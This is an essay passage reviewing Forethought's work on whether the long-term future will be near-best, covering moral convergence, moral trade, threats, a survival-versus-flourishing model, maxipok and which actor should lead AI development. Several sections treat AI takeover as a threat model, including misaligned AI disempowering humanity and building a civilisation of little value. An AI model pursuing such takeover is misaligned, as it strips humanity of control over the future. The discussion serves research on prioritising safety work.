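The argument's weak point is its claim that the moral truth would be alien. Most realists think that people already have some grasp of moral facts, or nobody would know that torture is wrong. If our intuitions are that reliable, the whole truth might surprise us, but we would probably recognise it. On the other hand, some leading theories already look alien. Many people who understand the case for hedonism, for example, don't want to fill galaxies with one repeated moment of bliss. Forethought also allows that on strong forms of realism, reflection might itself make people want to promote the good. So this half of the argument shows that discovering the truth might not be enough, but not that it probably wouldn't be.

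### If there are none

Forethought's second case concentrates on subjectivism, on which what is better depends on someone's preferences. In the simplest version, an outcome is better just if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then require the whole of society to adopt your current preferences, and it can't do that for everyone. (If all you want is a good life for yourself and your family in a tolerable world, you may not need convergence, because your view is easygoing.)

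More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. Forethought objects that ethics has too many "free parameters", choices that neither the facts nor consistency can settle. Two people who both end up as classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The philosopher Derek Parfit could find no quality common to the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. Many people also value sad films and exhausting exercise, so assuming that everyone values experiences that attract them and wants to avoid ones that repel them doesn't settle which experiences are good.

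People who aren't utilitarians would have to agree on more, such as which goods matter apart from wellbeing and how to trade them off. People can also differ in how they reflect, such as how much weight they give to simplicity and how far they are willing to move from their initial views.

Forethought refers readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has deeper doubts. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny, intricate machines. It can say only that the appeal is a bit like happiness, and it warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles whether he should believe it. If he had read the same books in a different order, this imagined self might have had other values, and almost any such self would approve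 of the process that made it.

If Carlsmith is right, even one person's reflection has no single end point. That makes convergence less likely, but it also complicates the claim that the future will fall far short. MacAskill suggests that antirealists judge the future by their idealised preferences. If each person has many possible sets of these, a common-sense utopia might do badly by some and well by others. Carlsmith suggests tolerating a good deal of this vagueness. Nearly all of his possible idealised selves would agree that torturing cats is a mistake, and perhaps he would do well to defer to any of them.

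Christiano is more optimistic. He considers only people's wishes for the distant future, not what they want for themselves in the near term, and thinks these wishes would not differ too much after reflection. Many people care especially about their own nation or species, but in his view wanting people with some arbitrary property to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish. He guesses that a world guided by a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than one guided by his own, and probably not a thousand times worse. He warns that he is thinking mostly of academics and intellectuals. Still, if his own values were exactly right and following them would lead to a best feasible future, a world ten times worse would have a value of 0.1, well below that of a mostly great future.

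The factor could be closer to two or to a thousand, depending on how much better the best use of resources is than the next-best uses. Free parameters lead to the loss of nearly all possible value only if a small difference in values is enough to cause that loss. Forethought's antirealist argument also relies on this thinly supported premise, so it doesn't independently support the idea that the target is hard to reach.

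Some commenters expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, especially people who resemble the commenters' present selves. Forethought agrees that this would help, but compares the expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

Even people who would converge under good conditions might never get those conditions. Competition could produce a future that nobody chose. False beliefs could spread because they are catchy, and some might discourage doubt so effectively that nobody who holds them gives them up. An early decision could also close off the best futures before anyone wanted them.

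### Trading with people who want something else

A minority with the right values might not need to convert everyone if it can bargain with them. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. Forethought considers such bargaining the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would count as one.

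Its main example has a majority who think common-sense utopia is about as good as things can get and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into common-sense utopia, and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each side then has almost everything it could want, since the utilitarians give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. Without trade, a group that started with a millionth of all resources would have achieved about a millionth of what it wanted. (Forethought has in mind minorities of at least roughly one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.)

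The utilitarians would have to offer something in return, such as their share of the Milky Way. The majority barely cares about other galaxies, so it might accept little for them, but it could hold out for more once it realised how badly the utilitarians wanted them. A lot depends on what would happen if the talks failed, and on when they take place. People who are not yet rich might settle for comforts they will soon have enough of, but once they have those comforts they may want galaxies. People bargaining now also don't know what they will value after reflection, which may make them more willing to agree on a fair procedure.

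Groups with different goals would have plenty to trade. Some might want rocky planets and others beautiful nebulae, and some might want resources soon while others might be happy to wait. AI could also make contracts that nobody can break and find deals that people would miss.

Trade works much less well between two linear views, because each wants every galaxy and values the last as much as the first. The best they can do is find a hybrid use of resources that both consider nearly ideal. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Similar views can be the hardest to combine. Two people who care about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

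A new calculation shows how good a hybrid would have to be for a minority to gain much by bargaining. Suppose one linear view has 1 per cent of the resources, another has the rest, and each considers the hybrid 90 per cent as good as its own ideal. The minority's best deal that leaves the majority no worse off puts a tenth of all resources into the hybrid and the rest into the majority's ideal. The minority then gets 9 per cent of the value it would get from controlling all the resources, up from 1 per cent. To get half of that value, it would need to start with nearly 6 per cent of the resources. If the hybrid were only 60 per cent as good on each view, the minority would need to start with a third of the resources, and at 50 per cent neither side could gain anything.

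The correct view's initial share therefore matters a great deal if that view is linear. Altruists might have an advantage, since few other people today want anything on a cosmic scale. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists' share of people with roughly linear desires will be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up 1 per cent of that group, and they would still have to agree with one another.

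Bargaining could also fail for reasons unrelated to the shape of people's values. If very few people hold power, there may be nobody among them with the right view to bargain for it. A majority could also ban whatever the minority values most. For example, most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could argue are among the best things money can buy.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

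Carrying out threats could be far worse. Forethought supposes that 1 per cent of all resources goes to making things as bad as possible. If goods and bads have equal weight and everything else goes perfectly, the future is worth 0.98. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, it is slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill has suggested weights of four to ten in draft work, which would make the future worth between 0.95 and 0.89, so threats on this scale would do little harm to a nearly perfect future. But a future otherwise worth 0.07 would fall to about 0.03 at a weight of four, and below zero at a weight of ten.

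Preventing threats could be difficult. The law already forbids blackmail and threats of violence, but nobody has found a clear legal line that excludes every threat to destroy something of value, and some parties might not agree to one. Forethought admits that it has not studied the subject closely. Little has been published on it, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely.

Forethought thinks that if nobody carried out such threats, trade would bring a mostly-great future on every kind of view except linear ones. This looks too optimistic for views that have a low ceiling and count goods and bads separately. On the lowest ceiling considered earlier, one bad star system among 10²² was enough to stop a future from being mostly great, and ordinary cruelty or neglect could produce one. People who hold such a view would have to pay everyone, everywhere, to avoid that cruelty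 and neglect.

### If nobody is trying

People who wanted only good lives for themselves might create a near-best world by accident, much as Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. Forethought thinks this could happen if total wellbeing is all that matters and anyone who has a good experience can tell directly that it is good. Everyone might then seek out the same wonderful experiences. But the best experiences may be impossible for humans to have, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interested people would also have no reason to create happy people who do nothing for them.

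Christiano argues that selfish people might fill the future with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival and get no joy from it, and would have no reason to change this. He expects altruists to create most of the future's value even if they control only 1 per cent of the resources. Other motives could add a little value, because almost any large project produces knowledge and feats of engineering, which may be good in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually stop when they have enough. For example, someone who needs books for work will own fewer than someone who loves owning them.

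In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader named Rafael asked why anyone should aim for the narrow target of a great future if they will probably miss it. He would rather improve what we have and settle for a very good future. Moorhouse replied that asking which actions make great futures more likely was only a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value, and he hoped both approaches would recommend similar things. Rafael then cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus's warning that the best option nearby may lie in the opposite direction from the best option overall.

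### From under 1 per cent to between 5 and 10

MacAskill used to estimate that the future, given survival, had an expected value of under 1 per cent of what it could be. Coming across some of these arguments led him to raise this to nearly 10 per cent, and after examining them more closely he lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. He calls the figure "my own best guess", so it is not a joint estimate with Moorhouse. It is not based on a survey or model.

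It also leaves out futures with astronomical suffering, which he calls a big caveat. A 5 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good would lower the estimate by about five percentage points, enough to cancel out the low end of his range.

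## Is more lost in mediocre futures than in catastrophe?

MacAskill's low estimate of what survival would bring doesn't settle whether people should work on improving the future or on making sure there is one. The supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, compares the two using a simple model:

$$EV = S \times F$$

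Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that makes a future of almost no value nearly certain. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe both this century and later. The model treats the chance of avoiding one in later centuries as fixed, so that chance doesn't affect comparisons between actions today.

Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe this century would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to 1 would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 72 per cent of that value, or 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

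| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from full survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio | Ratio for one percentage point of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 | 99 |

The ratio in the fifth column is the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), divided by the equivalent figure for Flourishing, F/(1 − F), so it is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill pointed out that if Flourishing is 10 per cent, it is the larger problem whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 90 per cent. His own estimate of the risk is a little under 20 per cent.

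Solving both problems would gain 92 per cent, more than the two separate gains combined (74 per cent), because survival is worth more when the future is better. If F were 1, the same 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would reduce expected value by ten times as much as it does when F is 0.1.

### What a ratio of 36 leaves out

Nobody knows how to raise Flourishing to 1, so it is more useful to compare small improvements, and the result depends on how one measures them. Suppose Surviving (S) is 0.8 and Flourishing (F) is 0.1, and one project works on each. If each project closes 1 per cent of the gap between its factor and 1, the one on Flourishing does 36 times as much good. If each adds one percentage point, the one on Flourishing does 8 times as much. If each raises its factor by 1 per cent of its current level, they do equally well, since moving S from 0.8 to 0.808 and moving F from 0.1 to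 0.101 each add 0.0008 to the expected value of the future.

All of these comparisons are correct, but we can't use the model to work out which kind of progress a year's work would produce. It does show that Surviving can rise by at most a quarter of its current level, while Flourishing can rise tenfold.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to measure progress by the share of the loss removed, which is a standard way of comparing causes. They then ask how neglected each problem is, and how tractable, meaning how large a share of it extra resources would solve. By this measure, even slight progress on Flourishing is very demanding. If F is 0.01, removing 1 per cent of the loss raises it to 0.0199, which almost doubles the value of the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 per cent of its current level sounds comparable, but could be far easier.

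Forethought guesses that Flourishing is a problem about 100 times larger than Surviving and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. If the last two factors roughly cancel out, as Forethought supposes, work on Flourishing is about 100 times as valuable. Yet in the supplement, Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable in value. The more cautious conclusion seems wiser because the guesses about neglectedness and tractability have little support.

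### Where does misaligned AI belong?

Peter Wildeford observed in *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction, that much of the risk of global catastrophe doesn't come from extinction. A model with only two factors has to assign the other catastrophes to one of them. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as lost if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If they had required a value of exactly zero, most AI takeovers would have counted as survival, because a civilisation run by AI is unlikely to have a value of exactly zero.

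Under the looser threshold, an AI takeover counts as a failure to survive if it destroys essentially all value, but as survival with low Flourishing if the AI goes on to create 1 per cent of the possible value. The same applies to human coups. MacAskill admits that this division can be unintuitive, but he and Trammell couldn't find a better one. They considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but found that line very blurry. They also think that futures outside human control could have considerable value, and that some people should be trying to increase it.

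The headline ratio depends heavily on how AI takeover is classified. Suppose that 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from takeovers by AI that creates nothing of value. If we counted those takeovers as failures of Flourishing rather than Surviving, S would rise to 0.99 and F would fall to about 0.08. The ratio would rise from 36 to roughly 1,130 without any change in what anyone expects to happen. Forethought says it doesn't want to win the argument by reclassifying AI takeover this way.

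The threshold also makes Surviving depend on the theory of value, so two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about humanity's chance of Surviving. On a linear view, perfect use of the Milky Way is worth one 20-billionth of a best feasible future, far below the threshold of 0.001. Reaching the threshold would take perfect use of 20 million galaxies. If events this century confined people to the Milky Way forever, that would be an existential catastrophe by this definition, however wonderful their lives were. On a view that puts a low ceiling on value, the same future might be about as good as possible.

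Suppose the world's long-term course will be settled by 2100, with a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 72 per cent chance of a comfortable future and an 8 per cent chance of the best feasible future. If the comfortable future is worth 0.002, then S is 0.8, F is about 0.10 and the ratio is 35. If it is worth 0.0005, it counts as lost, so S falls to 0.08, F rises to 1 and low Flourishing no longer appears to be a problem. But the expected value of the future has barely changed, and turning the comfortable future into the best one is still the largest opportunity.

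Very different expectations can also produce the same low value for F. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, an online essay, puts the odds of a near-best future at about one in ten, partly because people might defer to AI that is better at moral philosophy. If the other nine in ten futures were nearly worthless, F would be about 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if every surviving future were worth a tenth of the best. Mediocre futures account for most of the lost value only in the second case.

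### Who would come after humanity?

Preventing human extinction may save less value than it seems to, because another civilisation might use the resources humanity left behind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50 per cent if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe.

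If both chances are a half and independent, the chance that nobody takes humanity's place is one in four. This matches MacAskill's example, in which preventing extinction is worth 75 per cent less if we account for replacements as good as humans on average. If the replacements were a third better, preventing extinction would gain nothing. However, MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end might also make the planet much less habitable. The first chance may therefore be lower for the catastrophes that matter most.

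In the two-factor model, another species on Earth raises S, because life from Earth might still shape the universe after a pandemic killed every human. Aliens lower F, because humanity would take resources that aliens would otherwise have used. Suppose aliens would otherwise use half the resources within humanity's reach, would split that half evenly with humanity if the two met, and would use their share about as well as humans. Forethought's formula then lowers F from 10 to 7.7 per cent. But the formula seems to leave out the resources that humanity would lose to the aliens, and including them gives 6.9 per cent.

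AI takeover is different because the AI would probably build a growing civilisation and keep aliens out. If that civilisation were worthless, then on the figures above, preventing a takeover would be four times as valuable as preventing an equally likely extinction by pandemic. But this requires judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill argues that people willing to make that judgement have no strong reason to refuse to compare one human-led future with another.

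He put numbers on the distinction in a reply to Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the very distant future.) He thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though somewhat less for events with predictable effects. On this view, AI safety is "about who we want to guide the future". His estimate of nearly 20 per cent for existential risk is compatible with these figures because it includes takeovers that lead to nearly worthless futures.

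One commenter, Tristan Katz, saw compelling arguments that human extinction was the most likely result of an AI takeover. MacAskill replied that he was perhaps 80 per cent confident that humanity would survive the century even if AI disempowered it. Keeping some humans alive would take so few resources that it would be enough if a few AIs cared slightly about them or had made them a promise. Even if he is right, a small surviving population would add little value to a future that AI controlled.

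### Which worlds need saving?

Another argument, from Trammell, is that preventing catastrophe is worth less than it seems. A world that narrowly avoids destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways, so the future someone saves is likely to be worse than average.

In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, Flourishing is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it is badly run, Flourishing is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. If we then learn that someone has prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run rises from 50 per cent to 0.19/0.20, or 95 per cent, by Bayes' rule. The expected value of its future falls from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

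That figure assumes that the intervention would be equally likely to stop a catastrophe in either world. If it instead cut the risk by one percentage point in both, it would save as many well-run worlds as badly run ones, and the futures it saved would be worth 10 per cent on average. The discount should therefore be large for a war that only a reckless civilisation would start, and small for an asteroid that is equally likely to hit either. Whether AI takeover is more like the war or the asteroid depends on how much of the risk comes from careless institutions and how much from a technical problem that even careful ones would fail to solve.

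Saving the world could even be harmful on average. If the badly run world's future were worth −2 per cent instead of 1, the average over both worlds would still be 8.5 per cent, but a saved world would be worth about −1 per cent on average.

Some correlations have the opposite effect. It may be possible to get much more intelligence from a given amount of computing than anyone now realises. If so, AI would become dangerous sooner, but a civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Worlds saved from AI takeover would therefore tend to have unusually good prospects. Forethought thinks this consideration is weaker than Trammell's, but calls the question debatable.

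### Can anyone make the future better?

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his position is that work on Flourishing may not be tractable, and he and Trammell write that if the case for Flourishing fails, this is probably why. Their own argument that Flourishing is neglected points to one difficulty. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them by a tenth of a percentage point. People who work on survival can hope to gain support by showing that the risk is real, because others already want to survive. People who want distant galaxies put to good use first have to persuade others to care about this, and they may face opposition if, for example, giving rights to AI systems leaves humans worse off.

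A single company or country can also do less alone. A foundation can pay for bunkers, stockpiles of protective equipment or alignment research, but rules for digital minds and for space would probably need legislation or treaties. Many of these questions will arise late in the development of AI, when AI systems can do much of the work and today's proposals may be irrelevant. Forethought accepts that work on Flourishing looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, since new fields take time to produce results. When a newsletter reader suggested leaving the work until later, Forethought replied that this makes sense only if somebody will do it then, and that people generally overstate the argument for waiting.

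Michael Dickens makes a related objection in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). He writes that even if people can align AI, they will face other problems, such as moral error and the welfare of AI systems. He thinks they are nowhere close to solving these problems and may need to solve them before building superintelligence. Most research agendas rest on the assumption that more research is the answer, which he doubts.

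The supplement's general reply is that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. This assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem. If each doubling solves 10 per cent of a typical problem, one ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. But it is hard to see why this rule would apply when solving the whole problem means reaching a best feasible future. Nobody has come close to solving a problem of that kind, and when F is 0.01, solving even 1 per cent of it nearly doubles the value of the future.

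The historical reply is more convincing. A decade earlier, preventing AI takeover also looked hopeless, and there were almost no organisations to work for or fund. MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical too. Researchers then found promising approaches and founded organisations, partly by working on early versions of the problem in existing AI systems. Work on Flourishing could begin the same way, for example with the values that companies give current AI, or with property rights on asteroids before anyone can claim a star. The history of AI safety shows that a field can become tractable, but it is only one success, and people are less likely to remember speculative fields that failed.

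Hutchinson has a more basic doubt. Her strong intuition is that the effects of nearly everything people do fade over centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill answers that past societies kept changing because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, rivals invaded and inventions upset the existing order. Advanced AI could weaken all these causes. A government could, for instance, give an AI the job of enforcing a constitution and check later versions against saved copies of the original to make sure they hadn't drifted. Forethought compares history to a spinning roulette wheel, because history is unpredictable now but will eventually settle into a lasting state.

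This is a good reply to the claim that only extinction can last. But it doesn't show that anyone can tell now which actions will lead to good outcomes, and the value of working on Flourishing also depends on that. Hutchinson isn't sure her intuition applies to a world with superintelligent AI. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, added that preventing extinction has very long-lasting effects only if the risk later becomes permanently low, perhaps because people have spread through space. Spreading through space might also preserve their ideas and institutions.

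### Is the future all or nothing?

Bostrom's maxipok rule gives no weight to differences between futures that avoid existential catastrophe. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Nick Beckstead objected that the enormous stakes Bostrom had described are not a reason to favour reducing existential risk over other ways to affect humanity's long-term potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, develops this objection and examines what would have to be true for the rule to hold.

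In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. A world government would remove this risk but permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent through authoritarian control and lost diversity. If civilisation would otherwise be worth K, the gain from safety is 0.01K and the loss from the worse future is 0.05K, but someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government.

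The rule would be safe if futures came in two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other very good, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. It could hold because decent societies all tend towards the best one, or because value has a low upper limit, but MacAskill and Assadi reject both defences for reasons much like those in the *Better Futures* essays. It could also hold because the best use of resources is vastly better than the others, so a civilisation that doesn't aim for it achieves almost nothing by comparison.

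This last defence is awkward for MacAskill, because a milder version of the same premise is one of the main reasons to think that linear views make the target narrow. He and Assadi test the strong version, on which the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as the average of other likely, positive uses, and they are agnostic about it. Testimony like Russell's and Dostoevsky's supports it, but perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. If the strong version is true, a civilisation that puts the universe's resources to typical uses falls below the supplement's threshold of 0.001, and so counts as lost. Following Maxipok would then mean doing much of the work that MacAskill classes as improving Flourishing.

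The paper's best argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. If people who seek the best use of resources get 30 per cent of the galaxies and everyone else creates almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3 on a linear view, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the paper's online summary, replied that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good. That is true if the groups choose independently. For example, if a million groups each had a 10 per cent chance of seeking the best use, the share that did so would almost always be between 9.9 and 10.1 per cent. But if all the groups relied on similar AI advisers, changing the advice could shift the average.

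Another commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a version of the rule. The commenter argued that one counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and that critics need to show that some other rule would lead to better decisions. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most ways of locking in a worse future would lose over 90 per cent of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. This is plausible, and if it is right, the two sides would agree about many actual decisions. They would still disagree about cases like the world government, where a small gain in safety comes with a moderate, permanent loss.

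A third commenter pointed out that maxipok also has a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should last forever. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would avoid that problem by postponing the decision. A treaty on space or digital minds could expire unless its parties renewed it, and countries could temporarily ban claims on resources in space without agreeing on who should eventually own those resources.

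## When does it matter which human actor wins?

MacAskill expects a future that avoids catastrophe to be worth between 5 and 10 per cent of the best feasible one. That alone is no reason to prefer one country or company over another. Suppose the United States and China would each build a future worth 0.10, perhaps because both would fill space with happy, human-like lives when something much stranger would be ten times better. Humanity would lose nine tenths of the possible value whichever country led. The winner matters only if different actors would produce futures of different value. (An actor here is a person, company, state or coalition that could direct the most capable AI and so shape the long-run future.)

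### How far apart do the actors have to be?

Suppose two actors, A and B, are competing to build the most capable AI. Let s be the chance that alignment succeeds, so that whoever wins really does direct the AI, and let p be the chance that A wins in that case. The actors' futures are worth v_A and v_B, and a future under misaligned AI is worth u. An aligned future is then worth V = p·v_A + (1 − p)·v_B on average, and the expected value of the future is

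$$EV = sV + (1-s)u$$

Solving alignment completely would raise s to 1, and making sure of A would raise p to 1. The gains are

$$\text{Solving alignment: } (1-s)(V-u)$$

$$\text{Making sure of A: } s(1-p)(v_A-v_B)$$

The model multiplies A's victory by s because winning achieves nothing if A can't control its AI. The table sets s at 0.8, p at 0.5, u at 0 and V at 0.10. The model and its numbers are a new illustration, not a forecast.

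| Value of A's future | Value of B's future | Gain from solving alignment | Gain from making sure of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.072 |

The average is the same in every row, but making sure of A goes from doing a twelfth as much good as solving alignment to doing more than three times as much. Setting the two gains equal gives the condition for parity:

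$$v_A-v_B=\frac{1-s}{s(1-p)}(V-u)$$

With these numbers the fraction is a half, so the gap between the actors has to be half of the average, which means A's future must be two thirds more valuable than B's. That isn't a huge difference if value is a product of several factors, as in Forethought's toy model. Two actors who did equally well on everything except the treatment of digital minds would differ by this much if A scored 0.5 on that factor and B scored 0.3.

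The low average drops out of the comparison. If both actors' futures were a hundredth as valuable, both gains would shrink to a hundredth of their size and the ratio between them would stay the same. When u is 0, parity depends only on s, p and the ratio of the actors' values:

$$\frac{v_A}{v_B}=\frac{1-p}{s-p}$$

If alignment has a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 80, A's future needs to be only a quarter better than B's for guaranteeing A's victory to gain as much as solving alignment. At 60 per cent, it must be five times as good. If alignment is less likely to succeed than A is to win (s < p), solving alignment always gains more, provided B's future is no worse than extinction. This holds even in the most favourable case for backing A, where B's future is worth nothing. A good future then requires both alignment and a victory for A, so guaranteeing the less likely of the two gains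 more.

These figures compare complete solutions. Comparing gains of one percentage point favours alignment more, because p has 50 points left to gain and s has only 20. One point on s is worth 0.001 in the table's example. One point on p is worth 0.00032 if the actors' futures are worth 0.12 and 0.08, and 0.00144 if they are worth 0.19 and 0.01. A's future would have to be more than four times as valuable as B's for a point on p to be worth as much as a point on s.

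We could also raise the expected value of the future without choosing between the actors. An improvement that made each actor's future worth 0.025 more would raise the expected value by 0.020, as much as solving alignment would. When the actors are nearly alike, a low average value across their futures is a reason to look for improvements that either would adopt.

### American or Chinese hegemony

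In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives American and Chinese hegemony as an example of two human-led futures that people could compare. If people can justify ranking a human civilisation above an AI civilisation, he sees no "strong reason" to think they can't also justify ranking one hegemony above the other. In both comparisons, an event this century affects how good civilisation is, not just whether it exists.

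MacAskill doesn't say which country he would prefer. There is also at least one reason to treat the two judgements differently. Believing that few possible goals have much to do with anything people value may be enough to conclude that a misaligned AI's civilisation would be worse, but ranking the two hegemonies requires predicting how particular governments would use powers that no government has ever had. His remark is a good answer to anyone who refuses on principle to compare human-led futures, but it is no reason to be confident about which one would be better. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay, likewise distinguishes the claim that some possible AI would let its owner dominate the world from what it calls the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", which needs its own defence.

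Confidence matters because v_A and v_B are expected values. Suppose one actor's future would be worth 0.19 and the other's 0.01, but nobody has any idea which is which. Both then have an expected value of 0.10, so there is nothing to gain by backing either. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that A is the better one gains 0.014 in expected value by ensuring that A wins. Under the table's assumptions, they would need to be about 64 per cent confident for this to do as much good as solving alignment. Even if human futures vary enormously, then, choosing between actors only helps if people have some ability to tell in advance which would produce the better future.

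Who wins also matters only if the winner's influence lasts. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to leave one country or coalition far more powerful than the rest, since even a small lead could become decisive. Its leaders might at first be secure for only ten years, but they could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He thinks the American founders might even have steered the distant future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds its liberal ideals into institutions that AI enforces. If the winner's influence faded over the centuries, v_A and v_B would end up close even if the actors had started out very different.

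MacAskill thinks that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, and that most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Those other things include rules for space and the design of new kinds of beings, on which rival actors might make the same choices, so his estimate doesn't show that the winner matters more than alignment. In the illustration, uncertainty about alignment contributes s(1 − s)(V − u)², or 0.0016, to the variance. Uncertainty about the winner contributes s·p(1 − p)(v_A − v_B)², which is larger only if the values of the actors' futures are at least as far apart as 0.145 and 0.055. Variance also includes differences that nobody could have predicted.

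MacAskill anticipates the objection that human-led futures are far more like each other than like an AI-led one. He replies that they could still vary dramatically in value. A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose a future loses nine tenths of its value for each step between its leader's values and the right ones. Human leader A is one step away, human leader B is two, and a misaligned AI is six, so their futures are worth 0.1, 0.01 and 0.000001. A and B are much closer to each other than to the AI. But if the AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and A and B are otherwise equally likely to lead, solving alignment gains 0.011 in expected value, while ensuring that A leads instead of B gains 0.036. The AI's extra distance hardly matters because its future can't be worth much less than B's.

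### If value is fragile, are other people any safer?

A common argument for fearing misaligned AI assumes a loss at least as steep as nine tenths of the value at every step, so that figure is less arbitrary than it may seem. In its statement of that argument, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says that value is "fragile", so even an AI with values similar to ours would generally create a future of virtually no value. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of other people.

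Two sets of values may favour the same option in nearly every choice that people face today. But an agent who holds one set and has enormous power can search through far more possibilities and pick whichever scores highest by its own values. Among those possibilities, how well a future scores by one set of values may be unrelated to how well it scores by the other. If so, the future the agent picks is probably no better by the other set than a random arrangement of matter.

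People's values can come apart in the same way. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have the same kind of brain and often the same style of thinking. Given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would seek to empty it. Some of Yudkowsky's own examples of worthless futures, such as one perfect experience repeated forever, are ones that friends of Carlsmith's would welcome. If they would still welcome them after reflection, they are effectively "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky. (In a well-known thought experiment, a paperclipper is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.)

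Carlsmith draws another parallel between humans and AIs from the usual account of how an AI's values go wrong. In that account, a mind can correct its false beliefs when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects its values, so an AI that starts with a jumble of conflicting drives could resolve the conflicts in countless ways, most of them bad for us. Human minds are also jumbles of conflicting drives. Humans start much closer to one another than to an AI, but Carlsmith asks how close they must be to avoid the same problem.

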